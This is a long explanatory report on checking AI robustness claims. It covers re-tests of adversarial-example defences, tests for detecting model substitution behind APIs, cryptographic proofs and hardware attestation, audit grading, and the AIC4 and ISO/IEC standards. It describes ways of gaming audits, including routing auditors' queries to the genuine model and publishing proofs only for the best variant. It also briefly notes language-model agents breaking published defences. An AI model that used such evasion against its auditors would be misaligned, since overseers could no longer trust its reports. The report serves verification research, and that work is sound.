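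One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is useful only very close to where it is computed. The developers intended this and said so. They had attacked the model with 20 to 40 steps of PGD and similar methods, and claimed 50.0% accuracy for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 small random changes to each picture, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, far worse than adversarial training achieves alone. Another defence, which flags suspicious pictures, had a claimed detection rate of 71.4% but detected none of the pictures from an attack built for it.

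Both studies needed experts to think about each defence separately. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run in the same way, so they built AutoAttack from four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other the scale-free one. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes random changes to the picture and keeps those that help, with 5,000 queries per picture. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, and the developer has no settings to choose.

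They ran it on 49 models with no random component and got a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48. In the remaining case the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the developers had used a much more expensive attack. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. All nine randomised models also fell, seven of them by more than 10 points. These four CIFAR-10 defences give an idea of the range:

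| Defence | Accuracy with no attack | Robust accuracy, developers' figure | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018 version) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial Interpolation Training | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% |

Plain adversarial training is the weakest of the four by the developers' figures but the strongest after the re-test. A buyer who compared the published numbers would have picked the wrong product. The typical error was much smaller, with a median drop of about 4 points across the 46 models in the study's main comparison. Self-reported figures were nearly always somewhat too high, and about a quarter were badly wrong.

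Adversarial Interpolation Training also shows why an auditor can't simply repeat the developer's test. When Croce and Hein used only PGD with the usual loss, they measured 71.40%, higher than the developers' own 68.7%, so an auditor using a similar attack would have confirmed the claim. A black-box audit would have nearly confirmed it too, since Square Attack alone gave 66.88%. Across all 49 models, Square Attack alone gave a lower figure than the developers' for 17, while PGD with the scale-free loss did so for 45, so an auditor without access to gradients would have missed most of the overstatements.

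### RobustBench

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, the public ranking against which GREAT Score's inventors compared their method. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules for entry. A defence needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained model with the organisers, though not necessarily with the public. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. Developers who withhold the model can submit their own AutoAttack result for a time, but the organisers mark it "unverified" and may remove it.

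RobustBench's use of a standard automated attack, AutoAttack, is in tension with Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. To address this, RobustBench excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, include a random component, or solve an optimisation problem for every picture, because a standard attack is most likely to fail on these for reasons other than real robustness. AutoAttack also raises a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved, which is one of the signs on Athalye and colleagues' list. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and a separate column gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached.

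That column makes it possible to check AutoAttack itself. As of April 2026, RobustBench lists 98 defences for CIFAR-10 under the 8-step limit, and for 16 of them the lowest known figure is below AutoAttack's. In twelve of those cases, the developers' own test gave the lower figure, by less than half a point. The other four figures fell by 2 to 11 points. For k-Winners-Take-All, the organisers cut the figure from 18.50% to 7.40% just by running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one.

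The remaining three each add a component to a robust model that was already in the ranking. The component seemed to help under AutoAttack and to hurt under a stronger attack. The top-ranked model scores 73.71% on its own. Adding a component called MeanSparse raised the score to 75.28% under AutoAttack, which put the combination in first place, but it fell to second when the stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. Stable Neural ODE started from a model with 66.58% and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, then 64.20% under the stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 classes, RobustBench lists 42.67% for the original model, 44.78% with MeanSparse and 42.25% after correction. The comparison is a little unfair, because the original models may not have faced an attack designed specifically for them. Still, a developer who reported only the AutoAttack figures would have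 been wrong to claim an improvement, even though the figures were accurate.

The current RobustBench record is 73.71% accuracy under attack, up from 66.56% in March 2021, and the newest entries date from 2024. A classifier with no defence gets 94.78% of the pictures right normally and none under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but objects that it shows too little about how much ordinary accuracy each defence loses.

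The organisers also make mistakes. In May 2022 Croce and colleagues announced a correction to their test of ImageNet models on blurred, foggy and otherwise degraded images. They had been needlessly resizing and cropping the images, and fixing this changed the order of the top two entries. Unlike most auditors of commercial systems, they publish their testing code, so the developers of the affected models could have found the error themselves.

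Even when a test is run correctly, its result depends on which pictures are used. Li and colleagues ranked ImageNet models under AutoAttack on 10,000 randomly chosen pictures, repeated this 100 times, and compared each ranking with the one from all 50,000. The average correlation was 0.907, with a spread of 0.0256. If they ranked the five ImageNet models used elsewhere in the paper, that amounts to roughly one swap between neighbours each time. Swaps are expected between models less than about a percentage point apart, because 10,000 pictures measure a robust accuracy near 50% only to that precision. These sets were drawn at random, though. If a model withstands the attack on half of the 50,000 pictures, someone who knows which half could choose 10,000 on which it scores 100%. An auditor should therefore draw the test set, or at least settle how it will be drawn before anyone sees results.

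### Re-tests since 2024

The pattern has continued with newer kinds of defence. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. RobustBench doesn't accept this kind of defence because it involves randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) re-tested two such defences, DiffPure and GDMP, using exact gradients where some earlier studies had used approximations, and found both less robust than their developers had claimed. In October 2026, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reported the same problem with privacy defences, which are meant to stop anyone reconstructing a model's training pictures. Researchers had tested these defences with fixed attacks and settings, and simple adaptations recovered substantially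 more.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the record and concludes that adversarial training holds up, though it scales poorly to large models, protects only against the kind of change used in training and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The overall finding is similar for language-model safeguards. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that defences which look promising under fixed tests can have serious hidden weaknesses, and *Position* (2025) argues that robustness is even harder to define and measure for language models.

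Researchers have also examined the attacks that re-testers use. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier comparisons of attacks for using mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets, and they offer a benchmark for ranking attacks. AI may eventually make expert re-testing cheap. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without human help. One agent broke 13% of the real-world defences, and a stronger model broke 21%. Those figures are from March 2025, and today's models are far more capable.

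A dispute over the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence shows how a re-test can go wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) argues that two existing checks for hidden gradients would have shown that the original evaluation was untrustworthy. A reply, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), found that the re-testers' near-zero accuracy came from images altered by up to 20 times the permitted amount. When changes stayed within the limit, the defence had some weakness but kept much of its robustness.

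### From academic defences to commercial products

The size of these errors probably doesn't carry over to a company's claims about its product. An academic defence is often a new idea that one small team has tested for a few months, while a company may have a dedicated security staff, or may have done no adversarial testing at all. Products also have parts that these experiments leave out, such as query limits and human review. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good result on RobustBench doesn't guarantee safety in real use, because real attackers need not respect its limits on pixel changes.

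A second worry is selection, because re-testers tend to pick defences that they expect to break, and a failed attempt is less interesting to publish. Tramèr and colleagues state that they published every evaluation they had initially selected, whatever the result. But they chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all thirteen doesn't show how often defences fail in general. Athalye and colleagues had less room to choose, as they took all the eligible papers from one conference. Croce and Hein's sample is the broadest, but it omits developers who didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code, and nobody knows whether those defences were better or worse. Where only code was available, they retrained the model themselves, so a few of their figures are for a copy of the developer's model.

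Re-testers also have interests in the results. Croce and Hein were introducing a new attack, which looked better the more defences it weakened. Aleksander Mądry, one of Tramèr's co-authors, had helped to develop adversarial training, which performed well in the re-tests.

This matters less for a claim that an attack succeeded than for a claim of robustness, because others can check a successful attack directly. Anyone with the model and the altered images can confirm within minutes that the model misclassifies them and that no pixel value has changed by more than 8 steps. Such a check exposed the error in the Ensemble Everything Everywhere re-test.

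## Proving which model produced a score: cryptographic proofs, protected hardware and graded evidence

Outsiders could re-test academic defences because they had the models, but an auditor of a commercial service usually has only an interface and a reported figure, such as 91% accuracy on noisy pictures. The developer may have measured that figure on a larger model than the one customers use, or on the same model before compressing it to save money. An outsider can look for signs in the service's answers that the model has been substituted. A cooperating developer can prove which model produced the score, using either cryptography or a processor that signs a record of what it ran.

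### Signs of a substitute in the answers

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to catch a provider that advertises one language model and serves a cheaper one. A common way to cut costs is quantization, which stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized version, but accuracy across four models ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Asking the model to identify itself didn't work well either. The answers could identify the model's family but rarely its size or precision, and a hidden instruction could often make the model output another name.

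Model equality testing compares a set of answers from the service with a set from a genuine copy of the model, using the same prompts. The auditor counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If both sources are the same model, answers should match across the two sets as often as within each set. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles answers between the sets many times and checks how often the shuffled gap is as large as the original. On smaller models, this test flagged a quantized version less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is also how often it flags an honest provider. It did better on larger models, but was less likely to catch a provider that answered some queries with the genuine model. Token probabilities are stronger evidence, but four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 didn't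 return them.

Honest providers also change outputs through temperature settings, repetition penalties and default instructions, so a difference alone doesn't prove substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for individual replies that remain improbable under the advertised model, because legitimate settings tend to shift all the replies together. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers another test, tried on quantized, fine-tuned, jailbroken and fully replaced models. Passing such a test is weak evidence that the model is genuine, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of 17 unofficial resellers, treats a pass only as a failure to find evidence of substitution.

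A provider can defeat these tests by recognising the auditor's queries and sending them to the genuine model. The tests also need a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders rarely have if the model is closed. In 2019 Canim and colleagues suggested avoiding the need for a copy by attacking the service through its interface and comparing its measured robustness with the supplier's claim. But black-box attacks alone would have missed most of the overstated figures that the academic re-tests found.

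### Proofs that reveal the score but not the model

A developer can fix its model's identity with a cryptographic commitment. The simplest kind is a hash, a short string computed from the file of weights. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. Once the developer has published the hash, anyone who checks it will notice if the model is swapped. The hash doesn't show how well the model performs, so the developer also needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs.

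South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that proves which model produced a score and works for many kinds of model.

1. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a set of equations linking inputs, weights and outputs, and generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. It runs the model on the test set in the ordinary way.
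3. For each test input, it proves that hidden weights with the published hash turn that input into that output.
4. It publishes the outputs and proofs, and anyone can check them and count the right answers. It can also combine the proofs into one that reveals only the final score.
5. Later, a customer or auditor who doubts a reply can challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced it.

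Because the challenge in the last step comes after the reply, recognising audit queries doesn't help the provider, as it could in the substitution tests. If the provider serves a substitute for 10% of replies and an auditor challenges 20 replies at random, the chance of catching at least one substitute is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Each operation in the model needs its own equations. For example, to prove that c is the larger of a and b, the circuit requires (c − a)(c − b) = 0, so c must equal one of them, and requires c − a and c − b to be at least zero, so c can't be the smaller. The proof system encodes all these values as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so a check at a random point from a much larger range will almost certainly expose a false computation. The checker doesn't have to repeat the calculation, and added randomness hides the weights.

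South and colleagues needed 3.1 seconds to prove one answer from an image classifier with 19,800 weights. At that rate, proving a noise test on 1,000 pictures would take about 52 minutes. For a language model with 250,000 weights, proving each token took 2,781 seconds, and the proving key was 219 gigabytes. Checking a proof took under three seconds in every case.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended such proofs to training. In its protocol, ZKAudit, the developer commits to its training data, proves that training on that data produced the committed weights, and then proves the result of any function the auditor chooses, such as accuracy on noisy images or a search of the training data for the test images.

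The ZKAudit paper reports what several audits cost at cloud rates. Checking whether a film-recommendation system was suppressing an item cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. Searching a set of 1,020 training images for copyrighted pictures cost $108. An audit that had to prove two full training runs cost $8,456. Checking each proof took about 10 milliseconds. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture. It also doesn't protect against poisoned data (data altered to plant a weakness), because a developer can prove that it trained correctly on such data.

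Proofs for large models have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for models of about 30 billion weights and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Model | Computation proved | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
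|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Language model, 250,000 weights | 1 token | 2,781 s | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s each, in batches | Yes |

The times come from different hardware, and the proofs cover different things. A Sable proof costs about 6.4 cents and covers every token of a reply, but each proof leaks a little information about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one after a given text. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

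These proofs also need exact integer arithmetic, but commercial services use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests run together. Developers therefore build an integer version of the model and prove claims about that version. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 chose the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. An attack that narrowly fails on the integer version could succeed on the version customers use, so a robustness score for one may not hold for the other.

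Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes proving the floating-point computation directly, by checking random samples of it and allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also checks only samples. Its commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, but its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and a single proof can miss an alteration. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for audits on demand, and sampling or protected hardware for services that answer a constant stream of requests.

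### Running the test in protected hardware

Hardware attestation replaces the mathematical proof with a signature from the processor. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area with encrypted memory that even the machine's operator can't read or change. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used one to run an audit that keeps both the developer's weights and the auditor's test secret.

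The protected environment starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The processor signs a statement containing the key and a hash of the software. The developer and the auditor check the statement, then encrypt the model and the test with that key and send them in. The environment runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When a customer later uses the service, another protected environment runs the model only if its hash matches the one in the log.

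Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists what the recipient of such a statement must check. The signature must trace back to the processor's manufacturer, the software hash must match an approved version, and the statement must include a fresh random number supplied by the recipient, to prevent replay of an old one. Passing all three checks shows which program ran, but not whether it was a good test.

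Schnabl and colleagues ran three benchmarks on protected hardware, using a version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights, quantized to 4 bits. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model at higher precision on an ordinary graphics processor produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000. The protected run therefore cost about 48 times as much, and 100,000 tokens took 15 hours instead of eight minutes. Their headline figure of 21.7 times compares the graphics processor with an unprotected central processor, which cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens. They expect the overhead to be as little as five times on graphics processors that support protection.

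The quantized model also scored lower on a general-knowledge test, answering 51.4% of questions correctly while the other version answered 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in precision and in the length of text each version could handle. Their protocol allows a developer to audit a quantized model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the first was made from the second. A robustness claim about the deployed model would need more than that statement, because it would also require evidence that quantization leaves robustness unchanged.

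Everyone must also trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have broken some protected environments through side channels, malicious interrupts and tampering with memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so readers can choose which signature to trust. But a single broken system could then leak the model and the test.

### Grading an audit from 0 to 3

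A valid proof doesn't show who chose the auditor or whether the auditor shares the auditee's blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposes a protocol that covers both questions and the integrity of the evidence. The protocol is designed for AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision, and for audits in which an agent is the auditor.

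| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and auditee share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | Same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Different model family, supplier and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a log that outsiders witness |
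| 3 | A party other than the auditee appoints the auditor, with enforceable access | No shared trained component, and checks that anyone can repeat | Records from protected hardware or, as it matures, cryptographically proved computation |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the auditee's own model to review the auditee's own account, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the overall grade is 0. An outside auditor who computes a GREAT Score would get at most 1 for ordinary, unsigned evidence, because the service could change any confidence score before returning it. ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers only the first column, impartiality.

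Shared components matter because AI auditors with the same weakness tend to miss the same faults. If each pair of n auditors has correlation ρ in what it misses, Ghanem and Al-Bander count them as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. Ten auditors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, and no number of them can count as more than two. The formula equates the variance of the group's average with that of a smaller independent group. It doesn't give the chance that everyone misses a fault. If each auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation is about 0.44, the chance that nine auditors all miss one is 4.64% under one model of shared failure and 0.94% under another.

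Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how little a weak audit might catch. In their example, an internal team uses a second AI agent from the auditee's model family to review the provider's logs. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, and that the team reports 60% of what the second agent catches. Both agents then miss 9% of faults for shared reasons and about 0.01% by coincidence. The second agent therefore catches 1 − 0.0901/0.10, or 9.9%, of the faults the first one missed, and the team reports 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%, of them.

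The 5.9% follows from declared parameters, and nobody has measured it in a real audit. Varying the shared-cause figure from 80% to 95% and the reporting figure from 40% to 80% gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 5.9% applies to two of the four kinds of fault in the model. For the other two, which include an operator rewriting the log, the result is zero because the model assumes ordinary logs would hold no usable trace. The model also leaves out anything the human team would find without the second agent.

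Taking the lowest grade makes sense if one weakness is enough to corrupt an audit, but a 2 in one column may not be worth the same as a 2 in another. In the same model, an internal team with a different AI system and hardware-attested records (1, 3, 3) reports at least 51.6% of each kind of fault. An audit graded 2 in every column has a higher overall grade but reports as little as 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three numbers.

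### Genuine records that mislead

Even the top evidence grade doesn't establish how much of a system a record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company, Certisyn, that recorded hashes of what it downloaded from 3,413 public addresses. Its program stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, and the downloads from 74 addresses were exactly that long, so the program had probably cut them short. Protected hardware could sign the hash of a shortened file, and the hash would be correct for the part the program read, but it would not be evidence about the rest.

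Their declared-scope rule requires every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the auditee left out and why. If a record doesn't state this, the auditor may use it only for conclusions about the part observed. Suppose a developer proves that its classifier labelled 910 of 1,000 noisy pictures correctly, but it started with 1,200 and dropped 200 as unreadable. If the classifier would have failed on all 200, its accuracy on the full set would be 76%, not 91%. A developer could also commit to many variants of a model and publish a valid proof for only the best. Requiring the developer to log every commitment and test run would expose this.

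A record can be complete even when the evaluation was the wrong one. South and colleagues point out that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. A service that sharpens its confidence scores for every customer could still prove that its committed model returned them. A proof could also have supported the published figure for Adversarial Interpolation Training, which AutoAttack nearly halved.

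The auditor can insist on the stronger attack, but proving its result is slow. AutoAttack's Square Attack alone makes up to 5,000 queries per picture. At 3.1 seconds per proof, proving them all would take over four hours for each picture that withstood the attack, even for the classifier with 19,800 weights, and proving the gradient attacks would take longer still. Protected hardware is more practical for these tests because it signs the result of the whole run. If an attack succeeds, the developer has to prove only the model's answer to the final altered picture.

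## Assurance reports and certificates: Germany's AIC4 catalogue and ISO/IEC 42001

Few companies supply cryptographic proofs or signed hardware records with their robustness scores. More often, an outside firm reads the company's documents and test logs and issues a report or certificate. Accountants have long reviewed their clients' own records this way, and one of their standards now governs reviews of AI cloud services in Germany.

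### How accountants treat a client's own records

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued ISAE 3000 (Revised) in 2013 as the international standard for assurance engagements on anything other than historical financial information. In these engagements, the responsible party answers for what is being examined, such as an AI service. The practitioner, usually an accounting firm, gathers evidence and gives a conclusion. The intended users, such as customers, rely on that conclusion. The responsible party often also hires the practitioner.

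ISAE 3000 allows two designs. In an attestation engagement (unrelated to hardware attestation), someone other than the practitioner measures the service against the criteria, and the practitioner concludes whether the resulting statement contains a material error, meaning one big enough to change a user's decision. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. For a claim of 91% accuracy on noisy pictures, the developer runs the test in the first design and the practitioner runs it in the second. Both designs need suitable criteria, which the standard describes as relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. For example, a pass mark that the developer picked after seeing its score would probably not be neutral.

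The practitioner also agrees to provide one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, it does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and concludes that the statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, it does less work and reports only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest a material error. Neither level corresponds to a fixed probability. A company can describe either as "independent assurance", so a customer has to read the practitioner's conclusion to learn which level was given.

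Financial audit standards cover material produced by the client in more detail. ISA 500, on audit evidence, requires the auditor to evaluate whether such information is reliable enough for its purpose. Where necessary, this includes obtaining evidence that the information is accurate and complete, and checking that it is precise and detailed enough. AS 1105, from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), lets the auditor test either the information itself or the client's controls over it. Under a 2024 amendment, when a client passes on electronic information it received from someone else, the auditor must find out where the information came from and test either whether the client changed it or the controls that would prevent changes. By the same reasoning, an AI auditor who gets an outside testing firm's report from the developer should ask the firm for its own copy.

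ISA 580 deals with written representations, which are signed statements from management, for example that it has given the auditor all relevant information. An auditor who can't get the required statements, or has good reason to think them unreliable, must decline to give an opinion. But a representation isn't sufficient evidence by itself for anything it covers, and even a reliable one doesn't reduce the auditor's other work. ISAE 3000 also requires the practitioner to ask for such statements.

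The distinction between accuracy and completeness in ISA 500, ISA 580 and AS 1105 is useful for test logs, although these standards cover financial statements and don't bind auditors of neural networks. A log is accurate if every entry matches what happened, and complete if no relevant entry is missing.

### What an AIC4 report covers

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) brought this kind of engagement to AI with its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021), which sets minimum criteria for cloud services that use machine learning. Providers adopt it voluntarily. AIC4 extends C5, an older BSI catalogue for cloud services of every kind. An early edition of C5, *Anforderungskatalog Cloud Computing (C5)*, names ISAE 3000 (Revised) as the audit standard and includes the provider's description of its system in what the auditor examines.

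Security and robustness is one of AIC4's seven areas. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, a Q&A about AIC4, says that criterion SR-02 requires the provider to consider AI-specific attacks in its risk management, including attacks that extract data from a model. The provider must analyse the possible consequences of a lack of robustness and put safeguards in place. The audit report must then describe for customers what form of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it, and its remaining limitations.

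*Quo Vadis AI?*, a 2021 guide from PwC, an accounting firm that carries out AIC4 audits, divides the work into steps. The provider screens for possible risk scenarios, assesses them in detail, chooses countermeasures, and tests whether these are suitable and effective. It repeats these steps regularly because attacks change. For a photo classifier, the scenarios might include camera noise, altered pixels and poisoned training pictures. The provider might train the classifier on attacked pictures and compare its robust accuracy before and after.

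The provider develops and runs these tests itself, according to *Explainable AI*, an account by the German chatbot company Cognigy of its own audit by PwC. The auditor first examines the design and implementation of the service against the criteria, and a few months later examines whether the provider's processes have worked effectively. At that later stage, an auditor might check that a provider that promised quarterly attack tests ran them on schedule and followed up the failures. The provider could pass that check even if its model failed many of the attacks, as long as it recorded the failures and dealt with them as its process required. PwC says that technical validation, which tests how the model itself responds to changed inputs, "may be necessary" in addition to processes and controls.

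BSI says it is an open question how far anyone can audit robustness, and that the existence of a report doesn't show that a service is robust enough for a given use. The customer has to decide that and bears the remaining risk. BSI doesn't select the auditors, take part in the audits or review the reports. It advises customers to ask for the AIC4 and C5 reports at the start and then regularly, for example once a year, and to analyse them closely.

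The companies involved make larger claims. Cognigy writes that firms such as PwC can "officially confirm the security and trustworthiness of AI applications". The accounting firm KPMG offers to help providers obtain "AIC4 certification", although BSI states that no certification procedure exists. KPMG also says an AIC4 audit requires a valid C5 attestation, while BSI says providers could in principle combine AIC4 with a comparable catalogue instead of C5.

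Cognigy's account contains two details that a customer should ask about. First, a provider usually goes through a readiness assessment with its auditing partner before the audit, so that risks don't first come to light during the audit itself. There they could lead to an "exception", a clear indication in the report of an existing risk. Fixing faults early is good for customers, but the final report may then omit how many there were, and the firm that advised on the fixes may also judge them. Second, Cognigy sells a platform on which customers train their own language-understanding models. PwC separately audited a Deutsche Telekom service built on it. A report on the platform can't show how well a chatbot trained on it later will handle misspelled or hostile messages.

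The 2021 edition of AIC4 is still current. BSI decided not to update it while international work on test criteria and methods continues. BSI wrote the criteria with random forests, boosting and deep neural networks in mind, and says they would need adaptations and extensions to cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train language models. BSI has replaced AIC4's parent catalogue, C5:2020, with C5:2026, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*. KPMG says the new version becomes binding for assessment periods from 1 June 2027.

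BSI has also published AI catalogues for finance and public administration. The finance catalogue links procedural questions to technical tests, including robustness tests, as usd AG's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* explains. This is closer to what a robustness audit needs, but each catalogue covers only one sector, so neither replaces AIC4 for cloud services in general.

### Certificates for a management system

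ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation governs the AI it makes or uses. The organisation assesses its own risks, selects controls, justifies leaving out any on the standard's reference list, and audits itself at planned intervals. Under one of the listed controls, on verification and validation, the organisation defines and documents how it tests its AI systems and the criteria it applies, which it sets itself.

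Suppose a company's documented risk assessment concludes that 60% accuracy on noisy images is enough for its product. The company could meet the control with a model that only just reaches 60%, if it tests every release against that threshold and acts on failures. A certifier should question an unreasonable risk assessment, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum robust accuracy that the certifier could enforce.

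AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. It covered four services, including Textract, which reads documents, and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. In November 2025 AWS completed its first surveillance audit, a periodic check between full certifications, with no findings. The result is good evidence that the certifier found no serious problems in how AWS manages these services. It doesn't measure how often Textract misreads a blurred invoice or how well Transcribe performs in a noisy room.

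A certificate also usually gives the public less detail than an AIC4 report, which describes the auditor's tests and their results. The certificate typically names the certifier, the standard and the scope, while the underlying audit report stays with the client.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds rules for AI on matters such as what auditors need to know and how to calculate the length of an audit. Under the general standard, a certifier can't offer consultancy on management systems. If it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that client. These rules keep a certifier from judging controls it helped design, though the client still chooses and pays the certifier. The rules don't require the certifier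 to re-run a robustness test.

### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series says about measurement

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks themselves. Part 1, an overview from 2021, groups assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range.

A toy network shows how a formal method works. Suppose it takes two pixel values, a and b, computes y = 2a − b, and answers "cat" whenever y is positive. In one picture a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1, so a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest possible y is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is positive, so no permitted change can alter the answer. This one calculation covers infinitely many altered pictures, so the auditor doesn't need to search for an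 attack.

In a real network, the method has to carry such ranges through many layers. In simple versions, the ranges grow at each layer until they are too wide to prove anything, while exact versions can take far too long. The proof also covers only the pictures the auditor chose and the permitted changes to them.

ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 describes how to use statistical methods to assess robustness, and refers back to Part 2. These methods estimate how often a property holds from a sample of cases, which makes them practical for large systems. The series describes how to measure robustness but leaves others to set the pass mark. Following a voluntary ISO/IEC standard doesn't automatically bring the legal benefit that harmonised European standards give under the EU AI Act.

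### Re-running 400 cases

Suppose a developer reports that its classifier has a robust accuracy of 91% on 10,000 test pictures under a named attack. It gives the auditor the model, the attack code and a log with the result for each picture. The auditor draws 400 of the pictures at random and runs the attack on them again. The classifier gets 348 right, which is 87%. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 400) ≈ 0.033

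so the likely range is roughly 84% to 90%. The reported 91% lies outside it. If the true figure were 91%, a random sample of 400 would contain 348 or fewer correct answers only about once in 200 tries. The claim fails.

The auditor can learn more from the same 400 pictures by comparing each result with the log. If the log lists 364 of them as correct, the re-run contradicts at least 16 entries. A few mismatches may be due to chance, because an attack with a random starting point can succeed in one run and fail in the next, but chance should produce mismatches in both directions. If nearly all of them favour the developer, a more likely explanation is that it tested a different version of the model or ran a weaker form of the attack. Either finding would be more useful than the 87%, because it would show the developer what to correct.

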